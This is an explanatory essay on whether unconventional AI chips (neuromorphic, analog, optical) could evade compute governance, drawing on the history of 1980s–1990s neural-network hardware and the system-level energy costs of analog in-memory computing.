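# What early neuromorphic hardware teaches about claims that new chips will escape compute governance

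## Compute governance and the claim that new chips will escape it

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing hardware that AI needs. Most of that hardware is mainstream accelerators, which are digital chips that companies buy or build in volume for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. These chips are used for training, which sets a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and for inference, which runs the finished model.

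Since the 1980s some engineers have built chips that work on other principles, computing with voltages, brief pulses like those of nerve cells, or light. Their designers have often promised to do the same work with a small fraction of the energy. Some observers now conclude that such a chip would put AI beyond the reach of rules that count and restrict accelerators. That conclusion combines several claims about engineering, markets and law. Earlier chips of a different kind, meant to replace mainstream accelerators for some AI work, provide evidence on most of these claims.

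### Why governments use hardware as a lever

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people have rights of privacy and association, but a chip is a physical object in a particular place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) builds on this difference and names four properties that make compute governable.

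Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one large facility that uses a lot of power. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. However, an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. For example, the United States tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their operations per second, memory and bandwidth.

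Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at process nodes (generations of chipmaking technology) of 10 nanometers and below. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs.

This concentration is the least secure of the four properties, and it can erode without any new kind of chip. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with older lithography tools. It forecasts that China's several hundred tools of this type will be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026, for Huawei to package into conventional accelerators.

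Governments and researchers have built or proposed four main instruments on these properties:

- Export controls require licenses for sales of powerful chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to remote use, so that, as BIS (2026) put it, data centers in third countries could not serve as a way around the restrictions.
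- Training-compute thresholds attach duties to a model according to the arithmetic that went into it; Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the European Union's line as 10^25 floating-point operations, beyond which the law presumes systemic risk.
- Reporting duties make data centers or their suppliers disclose capacity or customers, as in a US export rule in the Federal Register under which license applicants must list remote users in China and several other countries.
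- Treaty verification would let states check each other's hardware: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose tracking chips from the factory onward and monitoring every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent.

### One multiplication on five kinds of chip

Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying tables of weights by lists of inputs. Take a layer with two inputs, 5 and 6, and two outputs. The weights for the first output are 2 and 1, and those for the second are 3 and 4. The layer computes

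2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

That makes four multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. A large language model performs billions of MACs for every word or part of a word it produces.

A digital accelerator stores the weights in memory as binary digits. To apply weights of 2 and 1 to inputs of 5 and 6, an arithmetic unit fetches the 2, multiplies it by 5, holds the 10, fetches the 1, multiplies it by 6 and adds the results to get 16. Thousands of these units work in parallel. The result is exact within the precision of the number format, but the chip has to move every weight from memory to an arithmetic unit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) identifies this traffic as the main source of the energy problem that unconventional designs try to solve.

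An analog chip computes with continuous physical quantities. It can represent the inputs as voltages of 5 and 6 units and the weights as conductances of 2 and 1. By Ohm's law, the current through each element is voltage times conductance, so currents of 10 and 6 flow. When both run into the same wire, they add up to 16 without an adding circuit. A data converter, a circuit that translates between digital and analog values, then measures that current and may read 15.8 or 16.3.

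In-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights. In the analog version, the memory cells sit at the crossings of a grid, and each cell's conductance represents a weight. Inputs enter along the rows, and the outputs, 16 and 39, emerge from the two columns at the same moment, without the weights moving. There are also digital versions. Near-memory computing, a closely related approach, places small blocks of ordinary memory beside the arithmetic circuits.

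A spiking chip sends brief pulses only when there is a signal to pass on. In one simple scheme, inputs of 5 and 6 arrive as 5 pulses and 6 pulses within a time window. Each pulse from the first input adds 2 to the first output's running total, and each pulse from the second adds 1, which again gives 16. An input of zero sends no pulses and uses almost no energy, so the method saves the most energy when little is changing, as in the view of a motionless camera.

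An optical chip can encode 5 and 6 as the brightness of two beams. A passive element can only dim light, so the designer divides all the weights by 4. For the first output, one element passes half of the first beam and another passes a quarter of the second. A detector collects 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 units of light, and electronics multiply this by 4 to recover 16.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of nervous systems, include more than one of these kinds. In their survey, Katti and colleagues describe Intel's Loihi 2 as digital and spiking, while IBM's HERMES does analog arithmetic in a memory array. A result for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

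### The escape claim and a short reply

The argument that new chips will escape compute governance holds that all four properties could fail together. Suppose a chip could train and run frontier models on a hundredth of the energy. The 25-megawatt cluster would then draw 250 kilowatts, about as much as a couple of hundred American homes, and its owner could hide it in an ordinary commercial building. If the chip computed with currents or pulses, it would perform no floating-point operations, so regulators would have nothing to count under a rule written in those units. If an older factory could make the chip, TSMC and ASML would no longer control the supply, and a government that could neither see nor count the chips would have little chance of withholding them.

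Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, come close to this position. They write that neuromorphic hardware "slips through AI regulations" and that export controls based on compute thresholds may miss it entirely. Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, an inference chip that stores a model's weights in memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When running a 3-billion-parameter language model, it produced about 73 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) per second per watt as an H100.

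The conditions of that test favored NorthPole. It worked on a batch of 28, while the H100 handled one request at a time, without the efficiency a GPU gains by reading each weight once for many requests. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers throughout, where the H100 used 16-bit activations, and the model was tiny by frontier standards. The test is even weaker evidence that new chips escape limits based on counting operations, because the model was an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and each token takes roughly 3 billion MACs on any chip.

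Journalists have made the geopolitical version of the claim. When a photonic computing laboratory opened in Shanghai in June 2026, *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) described light-based chips as Beijing's "strategic route around" American export restrictions.

Some supporters of strict controls share part of the worry. Scher and colleagues note that a data center with more efficient chips "would be easier to conceal", and their draft treaty would restrict research on such chips for that reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for rogue data centers, so low power use would do less to help a violator avoid detection. It also lists defining an AI chip as an open problem, and unconventional designs make that harder.

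Sastry and colleagues answered the escape claim briefly in footnote 128 of their report. They wrote that much better hardware would change AI development but not necessarily the importance of compute governance. They considered neuromorphic chips useful mainly for inference and likely to need the silicon supply chain in the short term, and they called optical computing "mostly speculative". They added that developers would still need computing power in any case. They made this judgment in early 2024 with little supporting argument, and it needs to be tested against what has happened since.

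The point about inference still describes the hardware fairly well. Katti and colleagues find that most neuromorphic processors run models trained on GPUs or other classical hardware, though Loihi and SpiNNaker, a design from Manchester, can train on the chip. They think racks of neuromorphic inference chips beside Nvidia's GPUs are unlikely in the near term. Their figures also show that some of the advantages are modest. Loihi 2 performs about 15 trillion operations per second per watt, against 5.65 trillion for the H100, but its total is 33.9 trillion operations per second, against 3,958 trillion. Matching one H100 on paper would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips, which together would draw about 260 watts, compared with the H100's 700. That is less than a threefold reduction, and it excludes any power needed to connect the chips.

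However, "mainly for inference" is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Ansari points out that extra computation at inference can change a model's risk profile without additional training, so a chip that only runs models could still matter a good deal.

Neuromorphic chips do depend on silicon, but that doesn't settle whether they could escape compute governance. The chips surveyed by Katti and colleagues are made with silicon processes between 7 and 65 nanometers. Export controls get their force from the most advanced part of the industry, and many more factories can make chips at 28 or 65 nanometers. In *Controlling Light*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that photonic chips would replace electronic ones soon, but thought photonics might offer China a partial path to the leading edge that avoids the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

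The description "mostly speculative" has held up worst, at least commercially. Lightelligence, the startup behind the Shanghai laboratory, listed its shares in Hong Kong in April 2026 and, according to Stan, claims to be the first company to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing at scale. But Jiang (2026) reported in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* that the laboratory's director said fundamental scientific challenges keep such chips from reaching their theoretical performance.

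### What would have to be true

For a new chip to defeat compute governance, five things have to hold.

1. The saving holds for a whole system. Memory, data converters, networking and cooling all draw power, and a data center is only as easy to hide as its total consumption allows.
2. The saving lasts. Every claimed gain has a comparator, the chip, model and numerical precision against which somebody measured it, and comparators age. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reported a gain over the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.
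3. The chip runs the models that matter. The same Chinese chip earned its figure by modeling brain structures, which is a long way from training or serving a frontier language model.
4. Manufacturers can make it in volume. Kashif and colleagues themselves call the neuromorphic supply chain "still juvenile", with small production runs and high engineering costs.
5. The rules and chokepoints miss it, and go on missing it after regulators react. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US presumption that certain advanced logic chips from unapproved designers fall under export control, which could catch some new designs by default.

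If each condition had an even chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3 percent. This figure is only an illustration, and the conditions affect one another. Volume production tends to make escape harder, because a company that wants millions of competitive chips will usually want the best factories and the fastest memory, and governments already control the supply of those. But a chip can weaken governance without meeting all five conditions. A tenfold saving on inference alone would make a hidden inference cluster easier to run, even if frontier training did not change.

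A new kind of chip can succeed commercially without escaping compute governance. Google's TPUs differ in design from GPUs and have run much of the company's AI work for about a decade. TSMC makes them, and they sit in large data centers where anyone with access can count them. An optical or analog accelerator that cut the cost of inference by 90% could make its investors rich and remain just as governable, if it came from a known factory and went to known customers.

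Whether a chip escapes governance also depends on who is governing. American export controls might not reach a photonic chip that a Chinese firm designs, makes and sells in China, but the Chinese government could still count every unit, as could inspectors under a treaty that China had signed. On the evidence AEI presents, Huawei's conventional accelerators are already moving beyond those export controls, with no change in how the chips compute.

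## What the neural chips of the 1980s and 1990s promised and why they lost

Between about 1985 and 2000, AT&T, Intel, Siemens, Hitachi and several startups built chips for neural networks. Few of the chips sold well. They are useful evidence on whether unconventional hardware can displace conventional hardware, because the designers published their figures, customers tried some of the products, and enough time has passed to know the outcome.

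The designers hoped to gain speed and save energy. Bell Labs' *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989) called neural networks simulated on standard computers "far too slow to be considered useful" for most applications. The energy argument came from Caltech.

### Mead's energy argument

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), the Caltech engineer Carver Mead compared the energy that a computer and a brain use per operation. A typical microprocessor performed about 10 million operations per second on about 1 watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation. A whole computer, including its memory, wiring and power supply, used about 10^-5 joules per operation.

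Mead assumed that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and that a pulse reaches each of them ten times per second. If each pulse counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^16 operations per second. It runs on a few watts, so each operation uses roughly 10^-16 joules, a billionth of what the microprocessor uses.

Mead estimated that transistors, the smallest of which then measured about 1 micrometer, would shrink tenfold before they stopped working. That would fit 100 times as many into the same area and, by his reckoning, cut the energy per digital operation about 100-fold, to 10^-9 joules. At that level, a digital machine that matched the brain's 10^16 operations per second would still need 10 megawatts.

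| System | Joules per operation (Mead's estimates) |
|---|---|
| Brain | 10^-16 |
| Mead's analog retina chip | 10^-11 |
| Best digital chip he could foresee | 10^-9 |
| Microprocessor of 1990 | 10^-7 |
| Complete computer of 1990 | 10^-5 |

Switching one small transistor took about 10^-13 joules, a millionth of the energy used by a digital operation. Mead attributed a factor of 100 to wires, which hold much more charge than the transistors they lead to. The remaining factor of 10,000 arose because a digital machine switched about 10,000 transistors per operation. Designers could recover the factor of 100 in both digital and analog chips by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. Mead reported digital chips that had already cut power by a factor of 10 to 100 this way. To recover the factor of 10,000, he wanted to use the transistor's physics to do the arithmetic directly.

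Mead's evidence was a silicon retina, which his colleague Misha Mahowald had first built. Each light sensor connects to a point on a hexagonal grid, and resistive links join that point to its six neighbors. The voltages on the grid settle at a local average that gives more weight to nearby sensors. Each pixel outputs the difference between its own reading and that average, so uniform areas fade and edges stand out. A digital chip would need many multiplications and additions to do this. Mead counted the equivalent digital operations and calculated that the retina used 10^-11 joules for each, 10,000 times less than a digital design in the same technology.

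The retina was also flawed because no two transistors are exactly alike, which has been a problem for analog chips ever since. Under uniform light, the early version showed a random pattern instead of a blank field. A later version used ultraviolet light to let each pixel correct its own error.

Mead's comparison depends heavily on what counts as an operation, since a pulse at a synapse and an instruction in a microprocessor are different events. The estimates for the brain are also rough. With 20 watts and 10^14 synapses, which are also common estimates, the same method gives 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, 200 times Mead's figure.

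Mead's limit on digital silicon turned out to be wrong. Katti and colleagues list 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt for Nvidia's H100, or about 1.8 × 10^-13 joules per operation, which is less than one five-thousandth of the lowest figure Mead could foresee. At that rate, 10^16 operations per second would take about 1.8 kilowatts instead of 10 megawatts. The H100 figure is a peak for low-precision arithmetic, so it overstates the chip's efficiency, but correcting for that would not close a gap of this size.

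Stanford University's *Our Technology*, a page from a group that builds neuromorphic chips, credits Mead with correctly predicting that computers would use ten million times more energy than the brain. The group counts energy per instruction, but a single instruction on an AI accelerator can trigger thousands of multiplications. The prediction may therefore hold for general-purpose processors but fail for the chips that run AI.

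### Nine chips in one survey

Most companies that made neural chips marketed them on speed. In *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, Mark Holler of Intel compared nine designs, including one of Intel's. He measured speed in connections per second, where a connection is one multiply-accumulate operation with one stored weight.

| Maker | Connections per second | Bits (input × weight) | Weights per chip or system |
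|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Devices | 10 million | 1 × 16 | 2,048 (stored off the chip) |
| Bellcore | 100 million | 5 × 5 | 992 |
| Neural Semiconductor | 100 million | 4 × 4 | 1,024 |
| Caltech | 500 million | 5 × 5 | 65,536 |
| Adaptive Solutions | 1.6 billion | 1–16 × 1–16 | 128,000 to 2 million |
| Intel | 2 billion | 6 × 6 | 10,240 |
| Hitachi | 2.3 billion | 6 × 6 | 73,700 |
| Mitsubishi | 5.6 billion | 1 × 6 | 28,000 |
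| AT&T Bell Labs | 80 billion | 1 × 1–4 | 8,000 to 32,000 |

The nine designs varied widely. The fastest chip ran 8,000 times as fast as the slowest, but it accepted only black-and-white inputs because it was designed for handwritten characters. Some chips stored weights as electric charge, others as digital bits, and Hitachi spread its network over eight whole silicon wafers. Only three could learn on the chip. Holler's criteria were performance, capability, cost and flexibility, and his table has no column for power. The commercial record is therefore a more direct test of promises about speed and cost than of Mead's argument about energy.

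Holler thought the designers had pursued the wrong goal. Limited precision restricts how long a useful calculation can be. If each step is accurate to 1 percent, the error after 100 successive steps may be as large as the answer. From this he derived a rule of thumb that a system should use each weight about as many times, over the period of interest, as the weight has distinguishable levels. For tasks such as speech and vision, which people perform in about a second, that came to about 100 uses per weight per second, close to his estimate for the brain. Intel's chip could use each weight about 195,000 times per second, far above that figure, and ordinary computers about once, far below it.

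The neural chips were very fast, but the networks they could run were too small to be of much use. None of the nine chips in Holler's table had yet been proven in a real application. Holler called them "supersonic slugs" and doubted they would become a big business soon. He wanted a machine with 10 million weights that ran at 1 billion connections per second, which would be slower than several of the chips in his table but have far more memory.

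### Five attempts to sell neural hardware

Adaptive Solutions, an Oregon company, came closest to what Holler was asking for. Its CNAPS chip was fully digital and contained 64 simple processors, each with a multiplier, an adder and 4 kilobytes of memory. A separate control chip broadcast one instruction at a time, which every processor applied to its own data. In the Office of Naval Research's *A Decade of Neural Network Research* (1995), Dan Hammerstrom, one of the designers, explained how this suits a neural network. The output of one neuron goes to every processor at once, each processor multiplies it by its own stored weight and adds the result to a running total, and then the next neuron's output follows. With 256 processors, the system completes 65,536 connections in 256 clock ticks, or 6.4 billion per second at 25 megahertz.

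Hammerstrom's team wanted about 100 times the performance per dollar of the fastest workstation processors, and gave up some speed to keep the chip programmable. The chip was 26 millimeters on a side, one of the largest processor chips anyone had made, and included spare processors to make up for manufacturing defects. Customers used it to read Japanese characters, recognize military targets, process medical images and speed up Adobe Photoshop. Physicists used CNAPS boards to filter collision data in the H1 experiment (Misra and Saha, 2010, *Artificial neural networks in hardware*). Several of these uses had little to do with neural networks, and together they did not make a mass market.

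Siemens built SYNAPSE-1, a digital machine with a systolic design, in which arithmetic units pass numbers to their neighbors in step, so that one memory read supplies many multiplications. In Computer Architecture Today, Reetuparna Das lists it with CNAPS among 17 neural machines of the period from American, European and Japanese developers. None became standard equipment. Omondi and Rajapakse (2006) concluded in *FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* that hardware neurocomputers had never been widely used.

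The Ni1000 had stronger backers. Intel and Nestor, a Rhode Island company, developed it with money from the US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. It stored up to 1,024 examples of up to 256 features each and classified a new pattern by measuring its distance from every stored example. According to the developers' article in the Office of Naval Research volume, the chip could classify about 33,000 patterns per second, equivalent to 16.5 billion operations per second, while using 3 watts.

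Those figures imply about 1.8 × 10^-10 joules per operation, already below the limit Mead had set for digital silicon five years earlier. The operations were much simpler than a microprocessor's, with only 5 bits per feature. But Mead had compared his analog chips with general-purpose processors, and a digital chip specialized for such simple operations could close much of the gap without computing in analog.

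Nestor's engineers described six applications for the Ni1000, including fingerprint matching and product inspection. In a test at a live traffic signal in Louisiana, the chip detected vehicles with 92 percent accuracy by day, at night and at dusk. An existing image-processing system reached up to 95 percent in full daylight or at night but did worse at dawn and dusk. Fifteen years later, Misra and Saha still listed Nestor's traffic system among examples of neural hardware in use.

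Mail sorting shows why so much speed was hard to sell. A manufacturer built an Ni1000 envelope reader that could process 50,000 pieces of mail per hour. At that pace, reading a six-character Canadian postal code on each envelope means classifying about 83 characters per second. The chip could in theory classify 143,000 per second, but the board's interface could not supply data that fast. According to the Office of Naval Research volume, a scanner with a fast Intel 486, an ordinary PC processor, could read about 30 handwritten characters per second. This comparison is rough because a real reader also has to find and separate the characters, but the job seems to have needed a few PCs' worth of computing, or one PC a few years newer.

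Bell Labs had the best claim to a useful product, because its researchers developed the chips and the networks together. LeCun (2019) recounts in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the group he joined there in 1988 began with a grid of fixed resistors, which nobody could reprogram, and moved on to chips with adjustable weights. The ANNA chip stored its weights as charges on capacitors, with 6-bit accuracy, and refreshed them from ordinary memory. It used 3 bits for the signals between layers and added up the products as analog currents.

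ANNA ran convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to find the same feature wherever it appears. It processed a network of 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations of the day, and read postal codes with about the same accuracy. But that was only about 3 percent of its rated speed of 4 billion connections per second.

ANNA and a related chip, Net32k, came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and bank checks. The developers then dropped them for software on digital signal processors (DSPs), standard chips for fast arithmetic on sound and images. By the late 1990s, their neural-network system was reading between 10 and 20 percent of all bank checks in the United States without any special neural chip.

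Mead also founded a company, Synaptics, in 1986 with Federico Faggin, who had helped design Intel's first microprocessor. *Neurocomputing hardware* (Hammerstrom and Rehfuss, 1993) presented Synaptics' character-reading chip as one of three examples of commercial neural silicon, along with CNAPS and Intel's ETANN, an analog chip limited to about 6 bits of precision. In the mid-1990s Synaptics turned to laptop touchpads, which became its main business. Analog skill was valuable for touchpads because they sense small electrical changes under a finger, and the product did not depend on a neural network competing with software.

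### Why the chips lost

Some designers built a particular algorithm into silicon before anyone knew which algorithms would matter. LeCun says the early chips failed partly because they lacked flexibility or ran types of network with no proven practical use. Two of the three learning chips in Holler's survey used Boltzmann learning, which later lost out to backpropagation, a method that works backward from a network's errors to decide how each weight should change. The Ni1000's arithmetic units measured distances between patterns, so they could not compute the weighted sums in a convolutional network. LeCun is not neutral, since he invented convolutional networks, but later events support him on this point.

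Inflexibility cannot be the whole explanation, though. CNAPS was programmable, handled many algorithms and could do 16-bit arithmetic, and it still did not spread.

Limited precision did the most harm to chips that were meant to learn. During training, many changes to a weight are tiny, and a chip with low-precision weights rounds them away. Misra and Saha cite a study by Holt and Hwang, who found that 16 bits were enough to train a two-layer network by backpropagation under certain assumptions, and that at least 12 bits might be essential. Most chips in Holler's survey had weights of 6 bits or fewer.

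Low precision could also cancel out a chip's speed advantage even if the chip could still learn. Misra and Saha describe a measure by Cornu and Ienne that multiplies a machine's raw speed advantage by its "algorithmic efficiency", which reflects how hardware limits affect training progress. For example, a chip that makes each update 10 times faster but needs 5 times as many updates finishes only twice as fast.

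Precision mattered less for running a trained network. With 6-bit weights and 3-bit signals, ANNA read postal codes about as well as a workstation did, so low precision does not explain why Bell Labs gave up the chip. Analog chips were also hard to mass-produce and to keep working across a range of temperatures and voltages, according to Joel Davis, who edited the Office of Naval Research volume and supported work on such chips.

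Weak software affected digital and analog machines alike. In *Special-Purpose Digital Hardware for Neural Networks* (1996), Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn reported running a small network on two of the machines they had surveyed. It learned well after a reasonable amount of programming, but in most cases training was slower than on a workstation or only moderately faster. They concluded that users should choose their problems carefully, and that support software was only beginning to offer the versatility many researchers would need. This is stronger evidence than the makers' own figures because independent users timed a complete task. However, it covers only two machines, and a small network was unlikely to show parallel hardware at its best.

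The markets were also small. For most tasks nobody had enough labeled examples to train a useful network, so demand was concentrated in character recognition, speech and military work. Even in character recognition the neural network was usually one of several components, according to Davis, and speeding it up did little for the others. Low volumes kept costs high. Small design companies could often use only manufacturing processes one or two generations behind those of the large chipmakers, and they did not get mass-production prices.

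Meanwhile, general-purpose processors kept improving. According to LeCun, two years after ANNA, field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) could run convolutional networks just as fast. These are standard chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure, so anyone could buy one and use it for something else if neural networks went out of fashion.

This was the central argument of Amos Omondi's 2000 paper "Neurocomputers: a dead end?" Omondi and Rajapakse (2002) restated it in *Neural Networks in FPGAs*. By then, standard microprocessors ran at more than 1 gigahertz and executed several instructions at once, and digital signal processors were even better at the arithmetic that neural networks need. Omondi and Rajapakse thought that only off-the-shelf hardware made sense for the time being. They also complained that designers treated parallelism as a goal in itself, when users cared only about getting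 results fast enough.

Their criticism of benchmarks is still useful. Designers often announced that a chip ran some number of times faster than "this PC or that workstation", without explaining why they had chosen the test program or describing the computer they compared it with. Some compared a network running on bare hardware with a processor running many layers of software. Peak figures also varied between sources. Holler gave 80 billion connections per second for a Bell Labs chip that was probably Net32k, while LeCun gives 320 billion for Net32k. In the Office of Naval Research volume, an editor's note gives 25 billion operations per second for the Ni1000, and the article that follows it gives 16.5 billion.

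Misra and Saha took a more favorable view of the field a decade after Omondi's paper. They saw steady technical progress, conceded that commercial adoption had been slower, and argued that special hardware still had advantages for tasks such as compressing streaming video, which require processing large amounts of data in real time with little energy. This only slightly contradicts Omondi and Rajapakse, since a chip can be the best choice for a few tasks and still fail to displace the standard product.

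Competition from improving standard processors was probably the main reason these neural chips lost. Each chip avoided some of the usual problems. ANNA had a proven algorithm, adequate accuracy and a parent company with a use for it. CNAPS was digital and programmable, and the Ni1000 had Intel's factories and government money. But all three competed with standard processors that were cheap, getting better and already good enough for many of the jobs customers would pay for. Small markets made this worse, because few buyers needed the extra speed badly enough to accept an unfamiliar chip.

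### Which causes could return

Neural chips lacked data and paying users because of when they were made. LeCun recalls that before the internet, large datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as reading handwriting and recognizing speech. Training a simple network to read characters could take weeks on a workstation. By the mid-1990s most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, so a company making neural chips in 1996 faced a shrinking market, and interest took more than a decade to return.

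Google faced the opposite situation when it began work on its TPU in 2013. Mead (2022), in the retrospective *Neuromorphic Engineering*, quotes Norm Jouppi, who led the project, as explaining that if people used voice search for just three minutes a day, Google would have had to double its number of data centers to run the neural networks on its existing processors. The company had a large workload, knew which calculations it needed, and could justify a special chip without outside customers. The TPU delivered 30 to 80 times as many operations per unit of energy as Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs of the same generation. So Omondi's answer, which was reasonable in 2000, did not hold for specialized digital chips once demand had grown.

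Precision has also become less of an obstacle, at least for inference. LeCun points to work in which an 8-bit number system cut power consumption with almost no loss of accuracy in image recognition. Training still relies on more precise arithmetic. LeCun advised researchers to use 32-bit numbers so that when an experiment fails, they can rule out poor numerical accuracy as the cause.

Committing to one algorithm could easily become a danger again, because designing a chip takes years and researchers may change their methods in the meantime. The convolutional networks that ANNA ran were still central to image recognition when LeCun wrote in 2019, but language models now use transformers. A chip that gets its efficiency from one kind of calculation loses its advantage if that calculation stops being important. Most successful networks still depend on MACs, which lowers this risk today, but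 the networks have outgrown what most single chips can store, which makes a specialized chip riskier.

Software will probably remain a barrier too, though in a different form. In 1987 LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou had to write their own neural-network program, and outsiders could not freely use it until 2002. Good free software is now common, but much of it is written for GPUs. LeCun credits the success of GPUs to their wide availability, generality, programmability and well-supported software. A new chip has to work with the tools researchers already use, or offer enough to make them switch.

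In 1990 Mead wrote that adaptive analog systems used 10,000 times less power than comparable digital ones. In 2022 he estimated that an analog chip for inference could potentially use 10,000 times less power than a digital chip that stored all its weights on board. Digital chips had improved enormously in between, so the same ratio was now a far more ambitious target. His new estimate was still a calculation for a chip that nobody had built, and he listed serious obstacles: errors build up as analog signals pass through many layers, modern factories tune their processes for digital circuits, and small transistors vary more from one to the next. He thought the effort might be worthwhile where power consumption matters most.

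### What survived

Many ideas from the failed chips are now standard. CNAPS broadcast one instruction to many small processors, kept weights in memory beside the arithmetic, used low-precision numbers and included spare processors to cope with defects. Modern accelerators use versions of all four. Das notes that MANTRA I, a Swiss machine of the 1990s, had systolic arrays and adjustable precision, which later became common in AI chips. The TPU also uses a systolic array, with data moving in from one side, weights coming from above, and each arithmetic unit passing its results to the next.

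The resemblance does not prove that CNAPS or MANTRA I led directly to the TPU. Systolic computing dates from the late 1970s, and the market for computer games paid for better GPUs long before researchers used them for neural networks. The early designers had found a good way to organize the calculation, but others, with a larger market and better software, made it profitable.

Even the wafer-sized computer Mead hoped for turned out to be digital. In 1990 he argued that analog circuits were the best way to build one, because a wafer full of digital circuits would produce too much heat and a single defect could ruin it. His 2022 paper describes a digital wafer-scale system from Cerebras that works around its defects and uses water to remove 20 kilowatts of heat.

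In 1990, Mead identified two ways for chips to save energy: moving data less and, for a larger saving, using the physics of the device to do the arithmetic. Digital designers have since achieved much of the first saving, so the most successful ideas of the neural-chip era ended up inside mainstream accelerators. The second has so far played little part in the chips that train and run frontier models.

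## Why energy savings in the arithmetic shrink in a complete system

Device physics can make multiplication use very little energy, but multiplication accounts for only part of a chip's energy use. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) gives typical figures for digital chips. A 16-bit multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) uses about 75 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) in a 28-nanometer process, while reading one byte from a small memory uses about 1,000 fJ. Designers therefore reuse each byte many times, which brings a complete 8-bit MAC, including memory accesses, down to between 150 and 200 fJ. If the arithmetic used no energy and nothing else changed, such a chip would save at most half its energy.

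Katti and colleagues cite estimates that the gray matter of the human cortex also uses far more power for communication (about 1.67 watts) than for computation (0.05 watts).

Analog in-memory computing also saves the energy of fetching weights, but it adds work that a digital chip avoids, mainly the conversion of signals.

### One product through an analog array

The first output of the small layer in the first section had inputs of 5 and 6 and weights of 2 and 1. An analog array computes it in five steps. The details here come from a chip that IBM built for speech recognition, described in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023).

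1. A converter turns the digital inputs into analog signals. Instead of voltages of 5 and 6 units, IBM's chip applies a fixed voltage for 5 and 6 nanoseconds.
2. The two memory cells pass 10 and 6 units of charge into their shared column wire, and a capacitor at the end of the column collects all 16.
3. A second converter turns the result back into a digital number. On IBM's chip, a circuit compares the capacitor's voltage with a steadily changing one, and a counter measures how long they take to match.
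4. A correction step multiplies the number by one constant and adds another. Engineers fit both constants for each column in advance.
5. Digital circuits add partial sums from other arrays, apply whatever function the network needs and pass the result to the next layer.

Errors enter at almost every step. If the first cell has a conductance of 1.9 instead of 2, the column collects 15.5 units, and the converter has to round. On IBM's chips, about 1 percent of the weights were off target by more than a fifth of the largest weight. Conductances also drift over days, and the circuits at the edge of an array are never perfectly matched. To cancel part of this mismatch, the IBM team computed some products twice, the second time with the signs of both input and weight reversed, and added the results. This improved accuracy but used twice as many memory cells.

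A complete system also uses energy for more than multiplication, and even the cells can use a lot. Murmann calculates that applying half a volt across a 10,000-ohm cell for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 fJ, more than a complete digital MAC. Cells with higher resistance use less energy, but their values tend to vary more.

The energy the second converter adds to each multiply-accumulate (MAC) depends on how many rows share it. *SimSkip* (2026) models one 8-bit conversion as taking 1,930 fJ. If 512 rows feed the column, that adds less than 4 fJ per MAC. If only 9 rows do, as with a 3-by-3 image filter, it adds 214 fJ, and the conversion alone uses more energy than digital arithmetic would have.

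### A formula for the overall gain

A simple formula shows how much of a saving reaches the whole system:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c)

If the original system used 1 unit of energy, f is the share that went to the improved operation. When that operation's energy falls by a factor of s and the change adds c units of overhead, the new system uses 1 − f units for everything else, f/s for the improved operation and c for the overhead. Without c, this is Amdahl's law, which computer designers usually apply to speed.

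Suppose a new chip cuts the energy used for multiplication by a factor of 1,000 (s = 1,000), multiplication took half of the original system's energy (f = 0.5), and there is no overhead. The new system uses 0.5 + 0.0005 = 0.5005 of the original energy, so the gain is only about twofold. If multiplication took 90 percent of the original energy and converters add overhead equal to 5 percent of the original total, the new system uses 0.1 + 0.0009 + 0.05 = 0.1509 of the original energy, and the gain is about 6.6-fold.

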